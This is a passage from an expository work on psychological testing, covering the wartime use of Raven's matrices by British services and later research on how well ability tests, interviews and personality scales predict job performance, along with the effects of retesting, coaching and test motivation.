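| 3 | 29–39 | 40 | 42.5 | 44.1 | 39.3 |
| 4 | 20–28 | 20 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 19 or fewer | 10 | 5.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Army column best shows the fault in the norms, because the Navy and the A.T.S. turned some low scorers away and the Army did not. A recruit who solved 40 items was placed in grade 2, which implied he was in the top 30 per cent, but almost 36 per cent of the Army's intake did at least as well. The bottom grade held about half as many men as it should have, even though Vernon and Parry thought the Army's recruits slightly inferior to the population as a whole. An officer who relied on the grades would have ranked many of his men too high relative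 to others of their age.

### What each service did with a low score

In the Navy, the matrices score was one of several things the recruiter considered when deciding whether to accept a candidate. A recruiting assistant also gave each candidate a questionnaire about education, work and interests, a test for colour blindness and a short interview. The recruiter had no fixed pass mark, but he accepted few men from the bottom 10 per cent of the population unless he thought they had other exceptional qualifications.

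According to Vernon and Parry, the Navy accepted 74.4% of candidates between December 1941 and May 1942. It rejected 13.4% on medical grounds, 4.7% because it did not need their trade or they lacked experience in it, 2.6% for low matrices scores, 1.1% for poor education or illiteracy, and 3.8% for other reasons. Low scores therefore accounted for about one rejection in ten. The test's influence may have been somewhat larger, since each rejected man is counted under only one reason and some of those rejected on medical grounds may also have had low scores.

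The Navy's standard depended on the supply of men. In 1941 it could reject four applicants out of five, but by 1942–43 it had to take nearly four out of five. Later it could raise the minimum for most recruits to about the median of the general population. A man a little below average could therefore be accepted one year and rejected another, even though neither he nor the test had changed. Vernon and Parry opposed fixed critical scores partly for this reason.

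Once the Navy had accepted a man, the matrices mattered much less to his career. At the entry establishment he took a separate battery of abstraction, mechanical, mathematical and spatial tests. A personnel selection officer considered those results, along with the man's questionnaire and preferences, before recommending a branch.

The Army could not be as selective, because it had to take everyone who was medically fit. Sergeants gave the matrices at recruiting centres, and the Army rejected nobody on the test but used the scores to help share out able recruits among the branches that needed them most. In 1942 it moved the testing to primary training centres, where recruits spent their first six weeks and took the matrices along with tests of arithmetic, verbal ability, mechanical comprehension and physical agility. Clerks at the War Office then entered each man's matrices result on a punched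 card, with his age, medical category and recommended types of work, and used the cards to decide postings.

A very low score could still have serious consequences, but it led to a further examination before anyone made a decision. Selection officers referred about 14 per cent of recruits to a psychiatrist, including all those of very low intelligence. Many of these men went on to ordinary duties, while others left the Army or went to the Pioneer Corps, which did the Army's labouring work. Vernon and Parry considered the use of very dull men in the Pioneer Corps an outstanding success, with high morale and low rates of sickness and delinquency.

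The A.T.S. relied on the test most heavily. From 1942 its sergeants gave the matrices at recruiting centres, and it rejected between 5 and 25 per cent of the lowest scorers, depending on the number and quality of recruits it wanted. The centres held no interviews, so no interviewer could weigh a woman's other qualities against a low score.

Binet had worried that people would do badly on an examination on purpose once something depended on the result. Vernon and Parry thought that A.T.S. recruits were not tempted to do this, because most were volunteers and the others had chosen the A.T.S. over another form of service. An unwilling Army conscript, however, would have had a good reason to get the answers wrong if the Army had sent low scorers home.

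Officer candidates took a harder version, which Raven wrote in 1942. This was odd work for him if his son is right that he had persuaded a conscientious objectors' tribunal to direct him to "follow his own profession", though the son was a child during the war and his memoir does not date the hearing. Selection boards combined the harder matrices with a verbal test and an abstraction test into a rating from 0 to 10. They generally accepted nobody below 3, which was about the median for the whole Army. They judged candidates with enough intelligence on other things, and looked no more favourably on a 10 than on a 6.

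### How the test became too well known

Vernon and Parry believed that more people in Britain had taken the Progressive Matrices than any other single test. About a million candidates went through the Navy's recruiting scheme in the five years after it began, and some 700,000 recruits went through the Army's between 1942 and 1945. Nearly all of them saw the same items. Reusing items would hardly have mattered in Penrose's study, since few families had any reason to discuss the answers with strangers, but recruits could pass answers to friends and younger brothers who would soon take the same test.

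The Army's record-keeping also increased soldiers' exposure to the tests. The Navy filed every recruit's results centrally, so a selection officer could telephone for them instead of testing the man again. The Army had no easy way to find a soldier's earlier scores, and many soldiers who came up for a new posting took the whole battery again, some more than once. The psychologists drew up separate norms for repeated testing, but these only partly corrected for the effect of practice. Parallel versions of the main Army tests, with different questions of the same kind, became available only at the end of the war.

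By 1949 the services seldom gave the matrices, mainly because wide use had made the test "rather well known", in Vernon and Parry's words. They give no figures for how many recruits had already seen the items or how much this raised scores, so familiarity is the selectors' explanation, not a measured effect. The selectors were also dissatisfied for other reasons, including the test's rather poor reliability. The Navy also lost its trained recruiting assistants when the war ended. It replaced its recruiting-centre tests with six short ones that needed very little supervision and had several parallel forms from the start. The standard edition of Raven's test did not get a parallel form until 1998, when its publishers were still trying to deal with the test being well known.

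During the war, the Royal Air Force's main test battery included its own version of the matrices, in which recruits drew the missing piece instead of choosing it. This version was sometimes hard to score but seemed to be more reliable. For the Army, psychologists built an alternative from domino patterns. According to Vernon and Parry, recruits found the Dominoes test less attractive than the matrices, but it was more reliable and a closer measure of g. It did not depend on spatial ability, which mattered slightly in the matrices, though skill with numbers may have helped the weakest recruits a little.

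## Studies of job performance: what general tests predict in hiring

Vernon and Parry found the matrices a disappointing guide to vocational success, but they were judging one test in wartime. Over the past century psychologists have run thousands of studies on whether tests of general mental ability (personnel psychologists' term for roughly what Spearman called g) predict job performance. Most researchers in the field accept that the tests predict performance to some degree, but their estimates of the average validity coefficient run from 0.51 down to 0.22. They differ partly because they use different data and partly because they disagree about how to correct for range restriction.

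### How psychologists validate a hiring test

The railway could validate its puzzles with a predictive study, testing applicants, hiring some of them and collecting supervisors' ratings a year later. A concurrent study would be much quicker, because the railway would test signallers it already employs and collect their ratings in the same month. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 80 per cent of the studies in the main meta-analyses are concurrent. Most of the evidence about hiring tests therefore comes from people who already had the job and may have had little reason to try hard on the test.

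A single study is usually too small to estimate a test's validity precisely. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, put the usual sample at 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation is 0.25, studies of 50 people will mostly produce correlations between about 0 and 0.5 by chance alone. In the 1930s and 1940s, psychologists concluded from this scatter that the same test was valid in one firm and useless in another because of differences between jobs that nobody could detect. That belief lasted until the late 1970s, when Schmidt and Hunter showed that chance and other statistical effects could explain most of the scatter.

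Their remedy was meta-analysis. Researchers collect all the validity coefficients they can find and average them, usually giving larger samples more weight. They then correct the average, because employers want to know how well the test predicts real performance among applicants, but the studies correlate test scores with imperfect ratings of employees.

The correction for imperfect ratings is fairly uncontroversial. Researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability, which they estimate from how well two supervisors agree about the same employee. Sackett and colleagues cite average reliabilities of 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones. With a reliability of 0.61, a raw correlation of 0.22 becomes about 0.28. Researchers don't correct for errors in the test itself, because the employer has to use the test with its errors.

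### Correcting for range restriction

The other correction has caused most of the trouble. It uses u, the standard deviation of applicants' test scores divided by the standard deviation among those hired. If r is the correlation among those hired, the estimate for all applicants is

r_c = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The formula assumes that the employer hired on the test score alone. It also assumes that a given difference in score goes with the same difference in performance among applicants as among employees, and that performance varies equally around that trend in both groups. When the railway took the top fifth of its applicants, u was about 2.1, and the formula converts the correlation of 0.26 that the railway would find among its trainees back to the 0.50 among all applicants.

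With r = 0.28 and an assumed u of 1.5, r_c is about 0.40. With a u of 1.1, the correction adds less than 0.03 to r. r_c therefore depends heavily on u, which a concurrent study can't provide because nobody has tested the applicants. Meta-analysts averaged u over the studies that reported it and applied that average to the rest.

### How 0.51 became 0.31

Schmidt and Hunter reviewed 19 ways of choosing employees, from ability tests to handwriting analysis, and put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51. The figure comes from a study Hunter did for the US Department of Labor, which covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. It applies to jobs of medium complexity, which made up 62 per cent of those in the American economy. The figure was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

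Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed rule, also reached 0.51. Work samples, such as asking a mechanic to repair a series of faulty motors, did slightly better at 0.54. Schmidt and Hunter still considered general mental ability the primary measure for hiring. An ability test is cheap and suits applicants who have never done the job, and they thought psychologists understood far better what it measures than what an interview measures.

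Hunter's data came from the General Aptitude Test Battery, which had also undergone a change of use. Cucina and Hayes explain in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring* that state employment offices gave the test to unemployed people as career guidance and to refer them to employers. Hunter therefore compared the spread of scores in each job with the spread in the whole workforce, which gave a u of about 1.5. This comparison makes sense for a counsellor, whose next client could be almost anyone, but a company hiring signallers chooses only among the people who apply for that job.

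In 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens accepted the correction formula but challenged how psychologists had been applying it. They argued that values of u come mostly from predictive studies, where the employer may have used the test to hire, while most studies are concurrent and the employer had chosen people in some other way. Suppose the railway had hired the top fifth of applicants by their results in an interview, and those results correlate at 0.50 with puzzle scores. The spread of puzzle scores among its signallers would still be about 90 per cent of the spread among applicants, so u would be only 1.1. Sackett and colleagues argue that the test must correlate at about 0.70 with whatever the employer actually used to hire before the restriction matters much, and that different kinds of selection method almost never correlate so highly.

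They made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating u. The table compares some of the estimates from their 2023 article with the older ones. The last column gives the figure that they estimate the validity will exceed in nine settings out of ten.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
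| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

One of the journal's reviewers began by asking, "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago?" A committee of the US National Academies had published a similar finding in 1989. It estimated an average corrected validity of 0.30 for the same test battery, with about 90 per cent of the jobs falling between 0.20 and 0.40.

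Newer data give a still lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) pools 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation with job performance is 0.16 raw and 0.22 corrected. Sackett co-wrote an earlier version, so this is not an independent check on his method, though the method cannot explain the low raw figure. Sackett and colleagues pass on a suggestion that manufacturing jobs, which dominated the old data, have become less common, and that employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of good performance.

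Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, offer another explanation. They analysed 649 validity coefficients from four periods and found that applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in their scores, which they attribute to rising education. If a job advertisement asks for a degree, much of the selection on ability has happened before anyone sits a test. Comparing these applicants with the national workforce overstates u, and Steel and Fariborzi judge that the correction is now minimal in about 75 per cent of cases. On this account, the tests may measure ability as well as they ever did, but they are less useful to employers because applicants now differ less in ability.

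### What the critics say

Some critics reply that range restriction occurs even where no employer has used a test. Kulikowski, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that people end up in jobs that match their ability because employers look at education and interview performance, which are both related to ability. He also points out that the 0.51 estimate was for medium-complexity jobs, while the 0.31 estimate mixes all levels, which could account for some of the gap. Applying Hunter's u to 0.31 gives about 0.44, so the range restriction correction seems to explain most but not all of the difference.

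Cucina and Hayes cite an older review of clerical jobs in which the raw correlations were 0.23 in predictive studies and 0.21 in concurrent ones. If restriction were much more severe in predictive studies, their raw correlations should be lower. This is some evidence against Sackett and colleagues' view, although the two kinds of study also differ in other ways, such as how hard people try. However, Cucina and Hayes doubt Kulikowski's view that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly. They also note that only 4 per cent of the studies of the aptitude battery involved jobs that required a degree. The narrow spread of scores in Hunter's data therefore has no agreed explanation.

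Their main complaint is about the criterion. A supervisor may see little of an employee's work and may be swayed by office politics. Cucina and Hayes report average correlations between several kinds of reasoning test and three criteria, before any correction:

| Type of reasoning test | Training performance | Work simulation | Supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-verbal | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
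| Verbal | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Quantitative | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The first row, non-verbal reasoning, is the most relevant to a test like Raven's. Non-verbal reasoning hardly predicts ratings, and it predicts training much less well than the other tests do, which fits Vernon and Parry's conclusion that the forces had wanted education as well as intelligence. It predicts performance in work simulations much better than it predicts ratings or training, though that figure comes from five studies with 1,229 people.

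The contrast was even wider in Project A, a large US Army research programme. After correction for range restriction, general mental ability correlated at 0.15 with a factor based on supervisors' and peers' ratings, but at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency. The proficiency measure combined ratings with hands-on tasks and tests of job knowledge, so the higher correlation may be partly because people who do well on one test tend to do well on another.

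Sackett and colleagues accept that ability matters more for some criteria than for others. They distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance over months of ordinary work. A soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner is probably performing near his maximum. Typical performance also depends on effort, so ability should predict it less well. Cucina and Hayes answer that people in a research study may not be trying their hardest, and that proficiency at the core tasks of a job is worth predicting in any case.

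Woods and Patterson (2024), in *A critical review of the use of cognitive ability testing for selection*, propose immediately giving ability scores less weight in graduate and professional hiring, and eventually removing them. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "considered estimation" versus "conservative estimation"*, criticise the ranking of selection methods for comparing an estimate corrected for range restriction with an uncorrected one, and for comparing traits, such as ability, with methods, such as interviews, which can measure many traits. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that "conservative estimation" was their name for one narrow rule and that most of the objections do not concern that rule. Neither side had given way by September 2025, when several of the critics together published *In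 defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

A company that will judge its recruits by supervisors' ratings should probably expect an average validity between 0.2 and 0.3. The case for 0.51 is stronger when the criterion is skill at the work itself, and Cucina and Hayes concede that validity may be lower for ratings within one employer's pool of applicants. For training, the older figure is 0.56. It rests on the same disputed correction for range restriction, but Cucina and Hayes point to studies that made the correction in other ways and found similar values, including 0.55 across ten US Navy training schools. By 2023, Sackett and colleagues had not re-examined the training figure, but they still regarded ability tests as the best available predictor where training is long and expensive. The railway, which wants people who will pass a course, therefore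 has better grounds for using its puzzles than a firm that hires experienced signallers.

### From a correlation to a decision

A manager may find it hard to tell whether a validity coefficient of 0.31 is high or low. In 1939 H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that convert such coefficients into the share of accepted applicants who succeed. To use the tables, an employer also needs to know what share of all applicants would succeed if hired and what share it accepts.

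The calculation is simple when half the applicants are accepted and half of all applicants would succeed in the job. If scores and performance are normally distributed, the share of successes among those accepted is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the test's validity and the angle is in radians. This share is 50 per cent for a test with no validity, 60 per cent at a validity of 0.31, and 67 per cent at 0.51. If the railway accepted 100 of 200 applicants using a test with a validity of 0.31, 60 of those accepted would succeed, and 40 of those rejected would have succeeded too.

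The share of applicants an employer can reject matters as much as the coefficient. The next table is still based on the assumption that half of all applicants would succeed.

| Validity coefficient | Successes when accepting 80% | When accepting 50% | When accepting 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 53% | 57% | 62% |
| 0.31 | 54% | 60% | 67% |
| 0.51 | 57% | 67% | 79% |

An employer who hires the top fifth of applicants using a test with a validity of 0.31 does as well as one who hires the top half using a test with a validity of 0.51. A test also adds less when most applicants can do the job. If 90 per cent of them would succeed, hiring the top-scoring half with the 0.31 test raises the success rate only to about 94 per cent.

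Taylor and Russell counted every success as equally good. Lee Cronbach, who had written about construct validity with Meehl, wrote *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957) with Goldine Gleser, which treated testing as a problem in decision theory. In their account, an organisation chooses among several courses of action, each with outcomes it values more or less, and a test is worth what it adds to the average value of those outcomes, minus its cost. That gain has to be measured against the best decision the organisation could make without the test, which is rarely a random choice.

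An employer's yearly gain per recruit from a more valid selection method is the increase in validity, multiplied by the standard deviation of job performance in money and by the average standardised test score of those hired. Schmidt and Hunter put the standard deviation at no less than 40 per cent of salary, so at least $16,000 for a job that pays $40,000. If the employer hires the top half of applicants, their average standardised score is about 0.80. Compared with random hiring, a test with a validity of 0.51 then brings in about $6,500 a year per recruit and a test with a validity of 0.31 about $4,000, either of which would easily cover the cost of a printed test.

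The value of an ability test also depends on which other methods the employer already uses. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of a combination of six common measures, including a structured interview and an integrity test, with and without a test of ability. Leaving out the ability test lowers the validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on theirs. With the same salary and the same share hired, the test adds about $2,600 a year per recruit on the older estimates and about $600 on the newer ones. An employer who worries about group differences in selection rates could reasonably decide that the smaller gain is not worth having.

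Cronbach and Gleser also showed why a good test for selection can be useless for placement. Suppose a high scorer would be worth $4,000 a year more than an average one in either a signal box or the ticket office. The railway could not then use the score to decide which job to give a recruit. The score would help only if this difference were larger in one of the jobs, as it would be if signalling were more complex and the pattern in Hunter's data held. The wartime Army had to take every man who was medically fit, so it mostly had placement decisions to make and could not have judged the value of the matrices from a single validity coefficient.

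### Personality inventories

Employers have borrowed personality inventories from research, just as they borrowed ability tests. These inventories ask people how well statements such as "I keep my things in order" describe them. Trait theorists used them to find out how many dimensions they needed to describe how people differ, and by the 1980s many had settled on five: conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion, agreeableness and openness to experience.

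In 1991, Murray Barrick and Michael Mount published *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance*, a meta-analysis of whether these traits predict performance among professionals, police, managers, sales staff and skilled or semi-skilled workers. Many of the original studies used inventories built on other theories, so judges first sorted the scales into the five traits. Conscientiousness predicted performance in every occupational group, with a corrected correlation of about 0.22. Extraversion predicted it among managers and sales staff, whose work involves dealing with people.

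The result did a lot to revive personality testing in hiring, but in 2007 Frederick Morgeson and five colleagues, several of them former journal editors, criticized the practice in *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*. They wrote that personality tests have very low validity for overall job performance and that heavy corrections may have inflated some of the highest published figures. They did not entirely agree among themselves about faked answers. In their view, many published inventories should probably not be used to select staff, and an employer who did want to measure personality might do better with questions obviously connected to the job.

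The later figures support both the doubts and the advice. The estimates that Sackett and colleagues collected for general personality scales are low, and only the one for conscientiousness exceeds 0.11. Estimates for scales about behaviour at work are higher for all five traits.

| Trait | General scale | Work-specific scale |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Emotional stability | 0.09 | 0.23 |
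| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Openness to experience | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The change in wording can be as small as adding "at work" to "I keep my things in order". A signaller may be meticulous in the signal box and untidy at home. To answer the general item, she has to average the two or guess which one is meant, whereas the specific item covers only the behaviour her employer will see.

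These figures come from different sets of studies, so some of the difference may be due to the jobs or people studied. A 1995 experiment by Mark Schmit and colleagues avoids that problem. When they added a reference to school to the items of a conscientiousness scale, students' answers predicted their college grades better than answers to the original items did.

The new wording also changes what the scale measures. The work version is worse for a researcher studying general emotional stability, because it leaves out family, friends and everything else outside working hours. That same narrowness makes the scale useful to the employer, so Messick's point about the reading demand in a knowledge test applies here too.

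### What the ratings do not reveal

Other measures follow the same pattern. Four of the five best predictors in the 2022 review were structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples and a type of questionnaire about a person's past, all usually designed around a particular job. Sackett and colleagues take this as support for sampling the work itself instead of measuring traits that seem relevant to it. Moving the content of a borrowed research test closer to the job may therefore improve it, but only up to a point. Work samples and job knowledge tests are no use for choosing trainees, who have not learned the job yet, and a good structured interview takes time to design, while a general test is ready to use the same day.

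Questionnaires about people's past can be scored in two ways. Some developers score the answers by whatever distinguished good employees from poor ones in an earlier sample, and others by what they judge relevant to the job. The first method has an average validity of 0.38 and the second only 0.22, so an employer may be content to use the first even if nobody can say why it works.

But a test's correlation with job performance is not evidence of what the test measures. Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity of 0.51 for both ability tests and structured interviews, but that doesn't mean they measure the same thing. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between job knowledge tests and ability, so an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test still selects partly on ability.

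The ratings are just as hard to interpret. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, argue that only about a quarter of the variation in performance ratings is specific to the person being rated. To allow for this, they would multiply the squared validity coefficient by four, but *Operational validity correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* disputes this step. Ratings also correlate weakly with other measures of the same people's work. In the data Cucina and Hayes report, the raw correlation between ratings and work simulations is only about 0.20.

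Suppose the railway's puzzles correlate at 0.25 with supervisors' ratings. Signallers who reason well may make fewer mistakes, and their supervisors may notice. But better-educated signallers might also score higher on the puzzles and write clearer reports, which supervisors like. Or confident people might persist with hard puzzles and also make a good impression at work. Any of these could produce a correlation of 0.25, and correcting it for range restriction would not help to choose between them.

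To find out, the railway would have to measure education and confidence too, and check whether puzzle scores still predict ratings among people who are alike in both. It would also want to check whether the scores predict the errors that poor reasoning should cause, such as mishandling an unfamiliar combination of signals. Cronbach and Meehl asked for this kind of evidence. A railway that only wants to fill 40 places has little reason to collect it, but will need it if the work changes, because the correlation with last year's ratings may then no longer hold.

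## Experiments on practice, coaching and faking

Job applicants have more to gain from a high score than the employees and volunteers in most studies, so they may try harder, learn the questions or the rules behind them, or describe themselves inaccurately on a personality questionnaire. An employer with a fixed number of places will pick different people only if some candidates gain more points than others, because equal gains leave the ranking unchanged.

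### Taking the test a second time

People who take an ability test again usually do better, even without any teaching in between. In *Retesting in selection*, Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007) combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the norm group to about the 60th percentile. Gains were larger when the questions were identical, and when people had coaching as well as practice.

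A 1984 meta-analysis by James Kulik and colleagues found that people who retook a test gained 0.42 standard deviations if it was identical and 0.23 if it was a parallel form with different questions. About half of the gain therefore carries over to new questions, so people must learn something about the type of question as well as particular answers. Practice on an identical test also widened the differences between people, because those of high ability gained 0.80, those of middling ability 0.40 and those of low ability 0.17. But 18 of the 19 studies with identical tests used students, and ten of those used children in sixth grade or below.

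Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr (2002), in *Retaking Ability Tests in a Selection Setting*, studied real applicants to a law enforcement agency in the eastern United States. The agency gave the same test of vocabulary and reading comprehension every year from 1990 to 1993, and rejected candidates could retake it. The 4,726 who returned gained an average of 0.34 standard deviations on their second attempt. By the third attempt the gain was 0.76, enough to move an average candidate above three-quarters of first-time candidates. Of the recruits the agency accepted for training, 42 per cent had needed more than one attempt.

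Some of this improvement may be due to luck. People who fail a test have often had a bad day, and they tend to score closer to their usual level next time even if they have learned nothing. Van Iddekinge, Morgeson and colleagues (2011), in *Can I Retake It?*, estimated that this effect, called regression to the mean, explained 44 per cent of the gain among government employees who retook a promotion test.

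### What the extra points measure

In 2007 Jan te Nijenhuis, Annelies van Vianen and Henk van der Flier asked whether practice gains reflect g. They used 64 studies in which nearly 27,000 people had taken a battery of tests twice, and correlated how well each test measured g with how much scores on it rose. After statistical corrections the correlation was −1.00, so people gained least on the tests that measured g best. They concluded that the gains contain no g.

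That finding is about average gains, but second scores rank people less accurately on g only if people gain different amounts for reasons unrelated to g. If everyone gained three points for such reasons, the scores would measure g as well as before. There is some evidence that unequal gains of this kind happen. In Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad's *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests* (2007), a study of candidates in a real selection procedure, first scores had almost no correlation with a test of memory for associations. Retest scores correlated with it at 0.29, according to Van Iddekinge and colleagues. Candidates with good memories may have recalled more of the first test.

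Similarly, test scores correlated at 0.36 with training academy marks among police recruits who got in on their first attempt, but at only 0.24 among those who had needed several attempts. Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr suspect that rejected candidates had studied vocabulary, which raised their scores but did not help them learn criminal law. At the same level of ability, however, each additional attempt was associated with a training mark about 0.9 points higher out of 100, and recruits who had needed several attempts were less likely to leave. Persistence may be useful to an employer even though the test was not designed to measure it.

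Other studies have found that retest scores predict as well as first scores, or better. Van Iddekinge and colleagues were unusually well placed to compare the two, because employees who failed the promotion test stayed in the same job, and supervisors who did not know the scores rated them along with everyone else. Of the 275 employees who failed, 192 took the test again. Ratings were available for 136 of these, and they correlated at 0.27 with first scores and at 0.38 with retest scores. The test covered legal knowledge that the job required, so studying for it taught employees something useful, which is less likely when a police recruit studies a vocabulary list.

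Tests closer to general ability show smaller differences, but mostly in the same direction. Van Iddekinge and colleagues cite a study in which scores on the verbal part of a mental ability test, taken twice without coaching, correlated with a college matriculation examination at 0.46 the first time and 0.56 the second. For American college admission tests, the correlations with college grades were 0.50 for first scores and 0.54 for second scores, which is not a statistically significant difference. Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that even in the police study, retest scores predicted training marks slightly better than first scores did (0.31 against 0.27), though this difference could also be due to chance. Nerves and confusion about the instructions may distort a first score, and practice can remove them. The railway therefore has no general reason to trust an applicant's first score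 more than her second.

### Teaching the rules of matrices

Matrices tests are especially open to coaching because many items use the same few rules. In the invented item from the history of Raven's test, each complete row contained every shape once and every number of lines once. Someone who knows to look for that pattern can solve many items that look quite different.

In *How knowing the rules affects solving the Raven Advanced Progressive Matrices Test* (2015), Loesche, Wiley and Hasselhorn told some participants the rules behind the test's problems in advance, so that they only had to recognise and apply them. These participants' scores still correlated strongly with working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In two of three experiments, the correlation was higher than among people who had to find the rules themselves. In a fourth experiment, eye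 movements suggested that people who knew the rules were more likely to work out the missing piece before they looked at the options.

Teaching the rules therefore changes what the test measures without making the scores meaningless. Raven wanted to measure how well people find relations that nobody has pointed out, and a person who already knows the rules has less to find. An employer might still be content to rank candidates by how well they apply rules, as long as they all know them.

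Schneider, Becker and colleagues reported in 2020 that a short video explaining the rules of figural matrices raised scores. In an experiment by Freund and Holling (2011), students took matrices tests twice, and about half trained online daily in between. Hermes, Maier and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Training and Repeated Test Performance*, give the gains as 0.97 standard deviations for the trained group and 0.49 for the others.

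Teaching and practice may also help different people. Te Nijenhuis and his co-authors examined a South African study in which students received training on Raven's matrices. Low scorers gained more than high scorers, and the items measured g less well afterwards. Kulik found that high scorers gained more from practice alone. The difference may arise because able people work out the rules by themselves as they practise, while others need someone to explain them.

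### Ten candidates for three places

Suppose ten people apply for three places on the railway's signalling course. Coaching in the rules adds 6 points to a candidate's score, which is one standard deviation in the railway's norms and about what Freund and Holling's students gained from training and retesting together. The table shows each candidate's score if nobody is coached, if everybody is, and if only D, F, G and I can afford coaching.

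| Candidate | Nobody coached | Everybody coached | Only D, F, G and I coached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 40 | 34 |
| B | 32 | 38 | 32 |
| C | 31 | 37 | 31 |
| D | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| E | 29 | 35 | 29 |
| F | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| G | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| H | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| I | 22 | 28 | 28 |
| J | 20 | 26 | 20 |

The railway takes A, B and C whether nobody or everybody is coached, so a uniform rise in scores does no harm as long as the railway fills its places with the highest scorers. The rise would do harm if the railway accepted everyone who reached its old cut score of 29, because eight candidates would pass instead of five.

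When only four have coaching, the places go to D, A and F. B and C lose their places although their scores have not changed, and G and I do not get places despite having paid for coaching. If coaching improves the scores but not the reasoning, the railway also gets weaker trainees. Without coaching, D, A and F would have averaged 30.3, compared with 32.3 for A, B and C. If scores correlate at 0.50 with examination marks, as in the earlier example, the expected average mark falls by about 1.7 points.

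Two of the three places now go to different people, but the railway might not notice. The scores in the last column still correlate at 0.78 with those in the first, which looks like good agreement.

### Trying harder

Volunteers in a research study may not try as hard as people who want a job. The best-known evidence that this affects scores comes from *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (2011), which Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues have since retracted. The paper pooled experiments that offered some people a reward for doing well on an intelligence test. Across 46 samples with 2,008 participants, rewards raised scores by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. The gain was 0.94 in samples with below-average IQs and 0.26 in the rest.

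They included a 1978 paper in which the psychologist Stephen Breuning reported that prizes such as record albums and portable radios raised IQ scores. A US government investigation found in 1987 that Breuning had repeatedly fabricated results in other work, but the journal did not retract this paper until December 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), Duckworth and her co-authors then removed Breuning's data and repeated their analysis. The average effect fell but stayed statistically significant. However, all four of their tests now showed publication bias, the tendency of studies with positive results to be published more easily. After adjustment for this bias, the estimated effect was 0.16, with a confidence interval that included zero. They retracted their article in May 2025.

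The article also contained a separate study, which the researchers said needed no correction. Observers watched 15 minutes of video of each boy in a group of 251 adolescents taking an intelligence test, and rated how hard he was trying. IQ scores explained 5.0 per cent of the variation in whether the boys had jobs as young adults. After the researchers separated intelligence from the traits behind test motivation, intelligence alone explained 1.6 per cent. For school performance the figure fell by a much smaller proportion, from 40.1 to 31.0 per cent. IQ scores may therefore predict employment partly because they reflect whatever makes a person try on a test with nothing at stake.

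In *Is Trying Harder Enough?*, Bates (2025) ran two experiments in which online volunteers took two versions of a short test of imagining folded paper. Before the second version, he offered a random half of them £2 if they improved by at least one item. People also stated in advance how hard they would try. Because the offer was random, Bates could estimate the effect of effort by comparing how much the offer raised scores with how much it raised stated effort. In the first experiment, with 500 people, the offer increased stated effort, but the estimated effect of effort on scores was only 0.04. In the second, with 1,237 people, the estimate was 0.27, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62.

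Bates concludes that effort does not raise scores, but the second interval is also consistent with a substantial effect. The volunteers may already have been trying, and £2 is a small reward compared with a job. However, there is no longer good evidence that rewards raise scores by anything close to 0.64 standard deviations. An effect of 0.16 standard deviations would add about one point to a score on the railway's 40 puzzles.

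A reward for high scores could make the test a slightly better measure of ability. If all applicants try hard, effort explains less of the variation in their scores than it does among volunteers. Duckworth and colleagues thought motivation was less of a problem in tests for jobs and university places. The railway's norms would then be a little too low, because they came from people who were not trying as hard, but its ranking of applicants would be more trustworthy.

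### Giving the answers an employer wants

Applicants can't claim to have solved a puzzle they got wrong, but they can falsely claim to keep their things in order. Researchers have measured this misreporting in three main ways.

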